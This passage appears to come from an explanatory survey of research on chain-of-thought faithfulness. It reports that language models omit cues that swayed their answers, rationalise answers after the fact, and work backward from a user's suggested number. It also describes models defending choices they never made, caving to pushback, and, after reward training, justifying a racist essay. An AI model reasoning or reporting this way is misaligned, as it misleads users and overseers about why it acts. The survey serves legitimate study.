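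A model can also make a reasoning mistake in only one version of a question. Arcuschin and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether a newspaper article about Pope Francis visiting Brazil had appeared before one about bombings in Iraq. In two of ten answers, the model wrote that it could date the visit but not the bombings, so the article about the visit had probably come first. This doesn't follow, and the researchers found no such reasoning when they reversed the question.

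Some flagged pairs contain no rationalisation. Sometimes a model reasons correctly up to the last line and then gives the opposite answer, so the argument contradicts the answer instead of defending it. The researchers describe this as less common, but their automatic classifier found it in 94% of the flagged pairs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning and 69% of those from GPT-4o mini. These figures are rough, because humans agreed with the classifier only moderately on this label and a pair can have several labels. Still, they suggest that the overall rates partly measure slips in the final step.

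Bad arguments can lead to correct answers too. Arcuschin and colleagues gave six models problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. One problem asks for which positive integers $n$ the equation

$$2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$$

has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of values for $n = 2$, which failed, and then claimed that a "careful examination" ruled out every $n$ from 2 upwards. Its answer, that only $n = 1$ works, is right, but it had proved almost nothing. In a fresh chat, the same model judged that step to be invalid.

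Such shortcuts appeared in 18.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct solutions without extended reasoning and 4.4% with it. For DeepSeek, the rate was 3.7% for V3 and 1.2% for the reasoning model R1. For Qwen, it was 8.7% for an ordinary model and 2.4% for a reasoning model. The rate was lower with reasoning for all three developers, although the confidence intervals overlap for DeepSeek and Qwen.

### Rationalisation or unreliable memory?

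Arcuschin and colleagues call the pattern in the reversed questions "implicit post-hoc rationalization". They think the wording of the question biases the model towards yes or no, and the model then writes an argument for that answer. They acknowledge that the wording might instead affect which facts the model recalls, and that those facts then determine the answer. In that case, the page count the model recalled really did determine which book it called longer, so its explanation would be faithful and the error would be in its recall.

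One of their cases rules out the simplest version of this explanation, that recall is random. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning whether *Taal*, a 1999 film, came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, an obscure Tamil film. It answered yes 25 times out of 25, and also answered yes 23 times out of 25 when the question was reversed. It always dated *Taal* correctly, but it dated *Puratchikkaaran* before 1999 for the first question and after 1999 for the second.

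When asked directly for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, the model answered that it didn't know. With extended reasoning, or when the researchers wrote the start of its reply, it gave ten guesses, eight of them after 1999. If it had guessed the same way during the comparisons, it should have answered no to the first question most of the time. It never did, so its guess depended on the question.

But this doesn't show that the answer came before the date. Asking whether *Taal* came out later may make the model more likely to give the other film an early date, much as a leading question can influence a witness. The model would then infer the answer from the date it invented. Either way, the final replies mislead the user about how much the model knows, because it expressed doubt about the dates in about a third of its reasoning traces but in none of those replies.

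Arcuschin and colleagues give several reasons for preferring rationalisation as the explanation. Models lean the same way across many questions with the same property and comparison, and they often state a fact correctly in one version of a question but change it in the reversed version. Both observations count against random variation in recall, but wording that pushes recalled dates or page counts in one direction would produce the same pattern. The researchers also found that a probe on one model's activations could partly predict which way the model would lean before it wrote any reasoning. The probe result is evidence about when the lean arises, which the reversed questions alone can't provide.

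Their best behavioural evidence is pairs like the Ajay River one, where the facts stay the same and only the argument changes. In the median model, 18% of flagged pairs were of this kind, and in 52% only the facts changed. But a language model assigned these labels, and its agreement with human annotators about switched arguments was barely above chance. Humans confirmed only about a third of the switches it reported, and it missed about 40% of the ones they had found. Switched arguments clearly happen, and unreliable memory doesn't explain them, but 18% is not a reliable estimate of how often they happen.

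The researchers say they have not settled the direction of causation. In most flagged pairs, the evidence shows that the wording affected the answer and that the explanation left this out.

### When a hidden cue moves the answer

Researchers can be surer about what caused an answer if they introduce the cause themselves. They ask a question once without a cue and once with one, such as a note that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the expert.

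Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. For example, they biased models by arranging the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the Anthropic researchers planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time. DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

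Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions, and the hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. R1 acknowledged the hint 74.8% of the time, nearly double its earlier rate. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement, so a figure like 39% is not a fixed property of a model.

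The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a judge model that assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint put the rate at 53.9%. A second method, which first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", put it at 97.3%. The models apparently almost always mentioned the professor, but often without acknowledging that they relied on the professor's view. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may also mention a cue while checking its answer even if the cue did not influence that answer.

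Models were least open about a hint that said they had chosen a particular option (the target) in an earlier conversation. They acknowledged it in only 35.5% of the cases where their answer changed to the target. This suggests that a model's supposed past answers can influence it without appearing in its reasons. But only 650 answers changed this way, and some of those would have changed without the hint. Reordering the options alone moved 186 answers to the target. If a similar number of the 650 changes had nothing to do with the hint, the acknowledgement rate for the rest would be about 50%.

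Young also found that models mentioned hints far more often in their reasoning (about 87.5% of the time) than in their final replies (28.6%). GPT-OSS-120B mentioned them in 93% of its reasoning traces and none of its replies. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, which seems too strong, since final replies are often short and leave out most of the reasoning. Still, a user who reads only the reply will usually not learn about the hint.

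In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. The cues were signs of the user's preferences. In one scenario, the user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the context reveals the user's politics. The cue is either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it appears either in the user's message or in the result of a software tool the model called.

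They required the reasoning to state an intention to tailor the answer to the user, a stricter standard than a mention. Among answers that matched the user's preference, this intention appeared less often in every model's reasoning when the preference had to be inferred, and less often when it came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. The gap between the tool and the user's message ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. However, the cue may not have influenced some of the matching answers, since each preference had only two sides and answers matched the planted side between 43% and 58% of the time.

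Models may omit cues more often when their reasoning is shorter. In *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found post-hoc rationalisation and omitted cues in all the open reasoning models they tested. Both were more common when they told the models to skip or shorten their reasoning. Several leading commercial models now show users only a summary of their reasoning, so a cue missing from the summary may still have been in the original.

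### Why omitted cues and contradictory pairs are different evidence

A hidden-cue experiment resembles Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, in which the position of the stockings affected people's choices but nobody mentioned it. The experimenter knows one cause of the answer and can check whether the explanation includes it. If it doesn't, the explanation is incomplete, but the reasons it gives may still be genuine. For example, if the cue is a professor's opinion, it could tip a close decision that rested mostly on the stated reasons. The experiment also can't show how often unmentioned factors affect answers in ordinary use.

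Contradictory pairs come from ordinary questions, and they cast doubt on the stated reasons. If *The Great Hunt* has 800 pages in one answer and 600 in the other, anyone who sees both can tell that at least one figure is wrong. But a reader can't tell from the pair what caused the answers, or which explanation is unfaithful. "A lean towards no" describes the pattern without explaining it, and Gemini's argument about hemispheres may have been a faithful account of its first answer.

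Reversed questions also miss consistent biases. Suppose a model always judges the more famous of two books to be longer and invents page counts to match. It would give opposite answers to the two questions and pass the test. An experimenter could catch this by changing how famous a book appears to be, but would first have to think of fame as a possible cause.

The method also works best when there is a single right answer, as Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge. In the hiring example, the two recommendations conflict, but no fact settles whether experience or recent training matters more. A manager who saw both replies would know the model's advice was unstable but couldn't tell which argument was bad.

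## Whether the answer comes before the reasoning

The reversed questions didn't show which came first, the answer or the facts cited for it. To find out, researchers have to look inside the model or interfere with it, because a model may not arrive at its reasoning and its answer in the order it writes them.

### Two ways to write the same probability

Let $q$ be a question, $a$ the model's answer and $e$ its explanation. There are two ways to write the probability that the model produces this answer with this explanation:

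$$P(a, e \mid q) = P(a \mid q)\,P(e \mid q, a) = P(e \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, e)$$

Both forms follow from the definition of conditional probability, so they are equal for any model. Suppose the model in the hiring example recommends Applicant A, with the argument about experience, in 60% of chats, and Applicant B, with the argument about new methods, in 40%. The first form describes a model that picks an applicant and then writes a matching case, while the second describes a model that picks an argument and then names the applicant it supports. The manager would see the same 60/40 split in both cases, however many chats they opened.

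If the model writes its answer first, the explanation can't have influenced it. But even when the reasoning comes first, it may not have produced the answer. The activations that shape the reasoning may already favour one answer, and the reasoning may then just justify that answer.

If the question has already fixed the answer, researchers should be able to use a probe to predict that answer from the model's activations before it writes any reasoning. Changing the activations to favor a different answer should change the reasoning to match, and deleting the reasoning should not change the answer. If the reasoning determines the answer, a probe should predict it poorly before the reasoning begins, and deleting or altering an important step should change the answer.

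### Reading the answer before any reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small models from 2024 on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a statement contained an anachronism, whether a social action was acceptable, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the model's activations at the final colon, then let it reason and answer.

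For each task, they took 500 questions and averaged the activations for those the model went on to answer yes ($\mu_{\text{yes}}$) and those it answered no ($\mu_{\text{no}}$). The difference between the averages is a direction in the space of activations:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

They then measured how closely the activations for 500 new questions pointed along $w$. Their score, called AUC, is the probability that a question the model went on to answer yes ranks above one it answered no. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. These are the results for the two largest models, with each model's accuracy when it answered directly and when it reasoned first:

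| Task | Gemma 2 9B, direct / reasoned | AUC | Qwen 2.5 7B, direct / reasoned | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% / 87.8% | 0.999 | 75.2% / 87.0% | 1.000 |
| Social | 89.8% / 88.6% | 0.996 | 87.0% / 86.4% | 0.998 |
| Sport | 77.8% / 89.0% | 0.956 | 79.6% / 87.0% | 0.961 |
| Logic | 65.4% / 89.6% | 0.878 | 78.4% / 88.6% | 0.778 |

The probes were weakest on logic, where reasoning generally helped most, and Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out those answers as they write. That seems right overall, but weaker probes did not always coincide with larger gains from reasoning. Gemma 2 9B gained more from reasoning on logic than any other model, but its logic probe was the best of the five. Qwen gained 12 points on anachronisms, although the probe had ranked its eventual answers perfectly beforehand. Perhaps the information was there from the start and Qwen used it badly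 when it had to answer immediately.

A probe may be able to read an answer that the model hasn't reached yet. For example, a model may get 408 every time it works out 17 × 24 in writing, so the question determines the answer, even if the model needs the working to reach it. A probe can also pick up cues that correlate with the answer, such as a telephone in a sentence about ancient Rome. A near-perfect score does rule out that chance in the written reasoning often decided the answer. The activations at the colon are essentially the same whenever the model gets the same prompt, so no probe on them could predict answers that varied from run to run.

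Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to call a tool, meaning an outside program such as a weather service. Probes predicted the decision before the first word of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of questions. This early prediction matched the one made at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may still have changed some decisions.

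The results differ on harder questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracked two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, as they answered multiple-choice questions. It compared a probe with another language model that read only the reasoning written so far and reported any answer that reasoning had reached. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe was accurate from the beginning, well before the other model could identify the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved gradually.

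They also measured the gap between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement. For R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, so on the harder questions the written reasoning kept pace with the internal signal. For GPT-OSS, the gap fell less, from 0.435 to 0.227. Passages where a model backtracked or reconsidered appeared almost only in responses where the probe's confidence also shifted a lot, which is evidence against the idea that such passages are only for show.

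*Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that decided late in its reasoning whether to intervene. For most of the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision little better than a text-only baseline, which shows how well the wording alone predicts the decision. At the end, the probe's AUC rose to 0.976. When a model made the same kind of decision without reasoning, a probe could read it from the prompt position with an AUC of 0.997, against 0.621 for the text baseline.

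### Steering the answer

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe detects by adding the probe's direction to the model's activations while it writes. They then check whether the model's answer flips and what happens to its reasoning.

Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer along the probe direction $w$. For comparison, they steered it equally hard in random directions at right angles to $w$. The probe direction was more effective for every model and task, most clearly in the two largest models, which were less affected by random steering. In one sports example, the model had started from a true premise and answered correctly, but when steered it gave the opposite answer and justified it by saying that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't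 follow from them.

Any argument for a wrong answer contains a false premise or a faulty step, so these arguments were bound to have faults. We can learn more from the coherent ones, because general damage to the model's reasoning would be unlikely to produce a false premise that happens to support the new answer.

It's less clear what the steering changed. Cox and colleagues found that the direction often corresponded to a general concept, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, rather than to an answer label. Steering might therefore have changed how the model judged the facts, and the answer might have followed from that reasoning. They argue against this by pointing to the cases where the premises stayed true. But they also steered the tokens of the final answer, and they acknowledge that this may have directly forced a "yes".

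*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a test that separates these possibilities, though on a different task. The experimenters used steering to induce fear or sadness in models and measured their choices about risk. Limiting the steering to Qwen3-4B's reasoning did not reliably reduce the shift in its choices, so steering can affect a choice without being applied to the final answer.

Cox and colleagues had little success steering one reasoning model, although a probe could partly predict its answers in advance. The model may decide as it reasons, but the steering method may also be at fault. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) points out that a direction a probe can read isn't necessarily the best one for steering.

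Esakkiraja and colleagues succeeded in steering reasoning models. In one test, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool controlled the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play the song. When the researchers added the tool-calling direction, the model again noted that the tool only adjusted the volume, but then concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

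At the highest strength, steering towards a tool call flipped 62% and 53% of Qwen's decisions on the two sets of questions, and 21% and 79% of GLM's. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. Two judge models classified how the reasoning had changed and agreed on 161 of the 215 flips towards a tool call. In 108 of those, the model's reasoning contained invented facts, settings or wishes of the user. In another 48, the model acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it on weak grounds.

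Steering away from a tool call rarely had this effect. The judges found invented support in only 4 of the 88 flips they agreed on, and in most of the others the model hesitated. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, for example, the steered model pointed out that the request named no state, then asked for more details. The difference probably comes from the task, since a model has to make up any missing information to call a tool but needs only a doubt to decline. The judges also knew which response was steered and in which direction, which may have led them to look for signs of strain.

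Qwen's decisions were easier to flip when it reasoned. On one set of questions, the strongest steering towards a tool call flipped 62% of decisions with reasoning and 29% without. This would be surprising if the reasoning only justified a decision already made. But the researchers steered the model throughout its reply, so longer replies received more steering, which could also explain the difference.

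### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or added mistakes to it, then checked whether the answers changed. Later researchers have repeated both tests on newer models.

When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, no more than 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The main exception was Gemma 2 9B on sport, where 52% changed. Replacing the reasoning with a misleading argument had a larger effect, changing more than half of every model's answers on anachronisms. The models could mostly answer those questions without reasoning, so reasoning can override an answer that didn't depend on it.

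Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, found something similar in models that drive cars and control robots. When they replaced a driving model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning but kept the camera images the same, its score on navigation decisions fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. They also trained models to choose an action first and explain it afterwards, and these did better than models that reasoned first. The two kinds of model were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. Still, it suggests that the written reasoning wasn't essential to good driving, even though incorrect reasoning could make the driving much worse.

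How much reasoning a model needs depends on the task. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that models made the same decision to refuse or comply with and without reasoning for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) describes a test in which reasoning models had to answer after only the first quarter of their reasoning. They still correctly answered nearly half of the problems they had originally solved.

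Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence in a model's reasoning where its answer settles. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence. They excluded questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so the reasoning demonstrably helped on the questions they kept.

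Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b's answers to competition mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The jump came 13–23% of the way through the reasoning for Gemma 4, depending on the task, and 43–68% of the way through for gpt-oss-20b. Before the jump, models often gave one or more different answers with high confidence and then revised them, so some of the early reasoning was a real search. After the jump, the answer stayed the same even when the model later wrote that it should check its work.

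Scalena and colleagues then altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025, a harder mathematics competition. They compared changes before and after the jump:

| Numbers altered | Answer unchanged, altered up to the jump | Answer unchanged, altered after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They call the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. That is roughly true when the text is only lightly damaged. But when they altered half the numbers after the jump, 28% of the answers changed, so the model was still using that text to some extent.

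The later text may not all be rationalisation, either. A check that finds no mistake should leave the answer unchanged, as when a student adds up a column twice and gets the same total. To show that the checks are empty, researchers would have to plant an error that a real check should catch and see whether the model corrects it.

Corruption tests can also mislead in both directions. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) sets out the hypothesis that a model reading a finished chain of thought mainly copies the answer stated there, even if it worked through the steps when it wrote them. If so, altering a number might change the model's answer only because that number was the stated answer. Conversely, an answer that survives corruption doesn't necessarily show that the model ignored the text. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes reached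 the correct answer after corrupted reasoning even when the experimenters had removed the question, so they must have been using the corrupted text and repairing its mistakes.

These tests suggest that reasoning affects the answer most on multi-step logic, competition mathematics and hard science questions, and much less on recall, anachronisms, social judgements and refusals. The effect probably depends on how strongly the model favours an answer at the start, which can vary between questions on the same topic. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers stayed the same with and without reasoning mostly where the model's initial belief was strong, but that unfaithful reasoning was more likely where that belief was weak. An unchanged answer is therefore poor evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

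### Two circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Probes and truncation show roughly when an answer becomes available, but not how the model reaches it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the steps for individual prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a substitute for parts of the model out of "features", patterns of activation that often have a recognisable meaning, and mapped how the features influenced each other. They then suppressed features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the map predicted.

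In one case, the model had to calculate the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. It can't compute that cosine directly. The user's message added that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model's written reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8 and then multiplied by 5 to get 4, as if the two results agreed independently. (The true cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians.)

The map showed that the model worked backward from the user's answer of 4. It combined the 4 with the coming multiplication by 5 to get the 0.8 it needed. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from writing 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. When the problem instead contained the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, the model got the right result whatever the user suggested.

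This is the clearest evidence that reasoning written before an answer can still depend on that answer. However, the user supplied the answer, so the case doesn't show the model rationalising a view of its own. The map also doesn't show why the model used the hint.

In the second, simpler case, the researchers asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

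The explanation is partly right, because the model did use the last digits. But the map contained no step that carried a 1, and the explanation left out the estimate. Much like Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, the model again gave the account a person would expect. Both cases are demonstrations and don't show how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only a small part of what the model does.

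### How training can produce justification

Lindsey and colleagues explain the addition case by arguing that the model learned to add and to explain its addition in different ways. Training rewarded correct sums, and the model developed an internal method for producing them. It learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training data, which people had written about their own methods, so nothing required its explanations to match the method it used.

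The same is true when developers deliberately train a model on explanations. *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (2021) describes the usual set-up, in which each example has a text, its correct label and an explanation. Training maximises the joint probability of the label and explanation, which the paper splits into the same two forms as above, one for models that explain first and one for models that predict first. In either order, the model does best by reproducing the explanation in the data, and training does not penalise it for choosing the label on other grounds.

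Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, can produce something closer to special pleading. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, to reason and then answer. In one setting, they rewarded it for recommending an immediate payoff over a larger delayed one. In others, they rewarded it for choosing the delayed payoff, the safe option, or the risky option, or for complying with harmful requests. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and they trained it on the best and worst of these for ten rounds.

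They then tested the model on new prompts with written principles that required the opposite behaviour. As training went on, the model followed the principles less in all five settings and increasingly twisted them to support what it had learned to do. In one case, the model justified writing a racist essay by arguing that the anger it caused would raise awareness and so help combat racism.

Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a psychology term for reasoning toward a conclusion chosen in advance. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to score how motivated each piece of reasoning was, from 1 to 5, and the average rose over training in every setting. One of the researchers also scored 50 responses, and 46 of those scores were within a point of Gemini's. But Gemini was shown both the principles and the reasoning, so it may have rated responses as more motivated partly because they reached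 the forbidden conclusion.

The prompts also encouraged justification after the fact. In every setting except harmful requests, Howe and Carroll told the model to state what it thought was the correct response before it worked through the principles. When they instead told it simply to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly, so the effect doesn't seem to come from the prompt alone. It also appeared whether they had rewarded safe or risky choices, which makes it harder to explain the effect by a general preference for risk.

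Howe and Carroll point out that motivated reasoning can be faithful. A model might really reach its recommendation by misreading its principles, step by step, as it writes. Altering those steps would then change the answer, so the model would pass a corruption test even though training had slanted the steps towards that answer.

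## Explaining choices the model did not make

Howe and Carroll's model made the recommendations it defended, but researchers can also ask a model to explain a choice it never made, or one that someone else wrote into its reply. If the model gives a reason, that reason can't be what produced the choice. If it objects, it must have compared the supposed choice with something, such as its own earlier words or the activations that came before them.

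### The secret number game

Suppose a user asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". The model replies "DONE". A few turns later the user asks which number it chose, and it says 7. If a person did this, we would assume they had 7 in mind all along.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains why the same assumption fails for a language model. If someone plays the game a hundred times, the transcripts are all identical up to "DONE", and so are the model's internal states, because the model computes them from the text. If thirty games end with 7 and ten with 3, nothing inside the model at "DONE" could have distinguished the two groups, because the difference arose only when the software picked a token for the final answer.

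Setting the temperature to zero would make every game end with the same number, but that wouldn't show that the model had chosen it in advance. The model computes its answer from a context that includes the question "Which number did you choose?", and that question changes its state. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report or explanation of a choice as evidence that the choice or the reason already existed.

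This argument rules out a choice that differs from game to game. The model could still have chosen the same number in every game and reported it inaccurately, but Shkolnikov's experiments with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B make this unlikely. He showed each model ten numbered options, told it to choose one secretly, and wrote "DONE" on its behalf. When he later asked which option it had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. He then stated in the instructions that the secret choice for this game was number 8, and the models gave that option about 99.9% of the answer probability. When he asked for the value listed under the option instead of its number, they answered correctly in all 160 cases. They can evidently keep and report a secret written in their context, although a choice held only in their activations might be harder to report.

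Shkolnikov also had the software pick an option at random from the model's probabilities and left the result in the conversation. The models' later answers matched that option about 99% of the time, and when he asked why they had chosen it, they gave reasons for it. In another version, the instructions gave both a choice and a reason for it (the option was even-numbered), and the models repeated the reason. A user who saw only the two explanations could not tell which reason came from the context and which the model had made up to fit a random draw.

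Shkolnikov uses these results to dispute a finding by Yifan Luo and colleagues, who asked models about their secret at several points in a guessing game and concluded that the models' beliefs about it drifted. If a model's answers are spread evenly over ten options, two answers about the same game will differ 90% of the time, even though the model had no belief that could change. In his version of the test, the drift almost disappeared once the context contained a choice.

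The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher and covers only two open-weight model families. He also had to collect the drift data again after using the wrong version of Luo and colleagues' prompt. But the central argument depends more on how language models work than on his data. An obvious exception is a reasoning model that writes "I'll pick 7" in its chain of thought before replying "DONE". That model would have made a real choice, and it could report the choice later if that text stayed in its context.

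The argument also applies to the hiring example. Applicant A's eight years of experience may explain why the model was more likely to recommend A, but no fact about the applicants can explain why it recommended A in one chat and B in the next. If a manager asks about that difference, any answer that leaves out chance will be invented.

### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

In the secret number game, the model has not made an earlier choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) let models make a choice and then told them they had chosen something else, much as Johansson and Hall's experimenter did with photographs.

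Fifteen models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, chose the better reply in each of 200 pairs of chatbot replies and explained each choice. A follow-up message then congratulated the model on preferring the other reply and asked what made that one stronger. The model's first answer was still in its context.

In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 once accepted a choice it had not made. It had picked Response B, saying that B tried to steer the conversation towards practical steps while A was vague and repetitive. When told that it had preferred A, it agreed and explained that A was focused and addressed the request directly, whereas B went off on a confusing tangent. Either explanation could pass for a careful judgement, but the two contradict each other.

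This case was unusual, since DeepSeek-V3 caught the other 99 swaps in the pilot. In the main experiment, nine of the fifteen models accepted the false choice in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. Wu points out that a model needs no self-knowledge to catch the swap when it can read its previous answer.

To see what the models were relying on, Wu repeated the test with the reasoning removed from the first turn, leaving only a label such as "B". Acceptance rose significantly in four models, with the largest rise in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every swap, and acceptance fell in one model. In the abstract, Wu reports that blindness surged from near zero to over 50% and concludes that detection relies on "shallow text matching". That is a fair description of DeepSeek-R1, but the results for all fifteen models don't support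 so broad a claim.

It isn't clear why DeepSeek-R1 accepted so many swaps even though its original label was still in its context. Wu suggests that some models compare the user's claim with their earlier arguments, while others go back to the replies they judged. But a model might also treat the message as a request to list A's strengths, which it can do regardless of its earlier choice. Wu's control, which used the same wording with the correct label, tests whether being asked again is enough to change a model's answer, but not whether the models were simply being cooperative. Acceptance therefore shows that a model will defend a choice it didn't make, but the model may still have noticed the swap.

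Models were also more likely to accept a swap when their original preference was weak. However, Wu counted a preference as strong if it matched a human annotator's choice and weak if it didn't. This measures agreement with people, which may differ from the model's confidence.

In another condition, Wu told the models truthfully what they had chosen, then said the other reply was much better and they should reconsider. Wu calls this condition sycophancy, meaning changing an answer to agree with the user rather than in response to evidence. The median acceptance rate across thirteen models was 91.4%. Wu left out the other two models because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false statement about their choice.

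Most of the models that corrected a false statement about their choice still abandoned the choice when the user disagreed with it. This was sometimes reasonable, because many of these pairs were close. The researchers who built the dataset agreed with its annotators on only about 63% of comparisons.

### The same swap with people

Wu ran a similar experiment on 50 people recruited online. Each participant judged 20 pairs of chatbot replies. For four of these pairs, the page that asked for their reasons showed the reply they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps and missed or let pass the other 91%. Of the 50 participants, 39 reported none.

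A participant compared two replies to a question about why Lucifer is called the "morning star" and picked the one that traced the name to Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Most of the written reasons were not like this one. Wu used language models to sort them by which reply they referred to, then checked the results by hand:

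| What the participant's reasons referred to | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| The reply they had chosen | 34.5% |
| The reply they had rejected | 21% |
| Neither reply in particular | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the reasons clearly drew on the swapped reply. More than a third described the reply the participant had actually chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. These participants seem to have remembered something of their choice without reporting the swap. Nine people who reported no swaps during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so the 91% figure includes people who suspected something but didn't say so at the time.

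The models had access to both replies and their own earlier answer, while the participants saw one unlabeled reply and had to remember the other. These figures therefore don't show that models are better than people at recognizing their own choices. A fairer test would let people reread everything they had written, and they would probably catch far more of the swaps.

### Planted words and earlier activations

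A model can catch Wu's swaps by reading the text, so they don't show whether it can consult anything besides the text. To test that, an experimenter has to change the model's earlier internal state while leaving the text the same. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Opus 4.1.

Lindsey showed models a sentence and asked which word came to mind. He then used a prefill to answer for them with a random, unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn he asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually replied that it was an accident.

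He then repeated the test, but injected the concept of "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the planted word. The conversation text was unchanged, but Opus 4.1 now claimed that it had meant to say "bread" and made up an explanation of why the sentence had brought bread to mind. It then backed away from this explanation as too odd. In another example, where the connection was more plausible, it confidently defended its explanation.

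Lindsey measured how often a model called the planted word an accident, which he termed the apology rate, over 50 random combinations of sentence and word. Injecting the matching concept lowered the rate, most effectively in layers slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1. He included several controls:

- Injecting the concept of an unrelated word did not reduce apologies as much, so disturbing the model was not enough by itself.
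- Injecting the matching concept after the planted word, while the model was reading the question about it, did not have a similar effect. Having "bread" active at the time of answering therefore doesn't explain the result.
- He checked whether the models could still copy out the sentence under injection, in case the injected concept had simply overwritten what they read.

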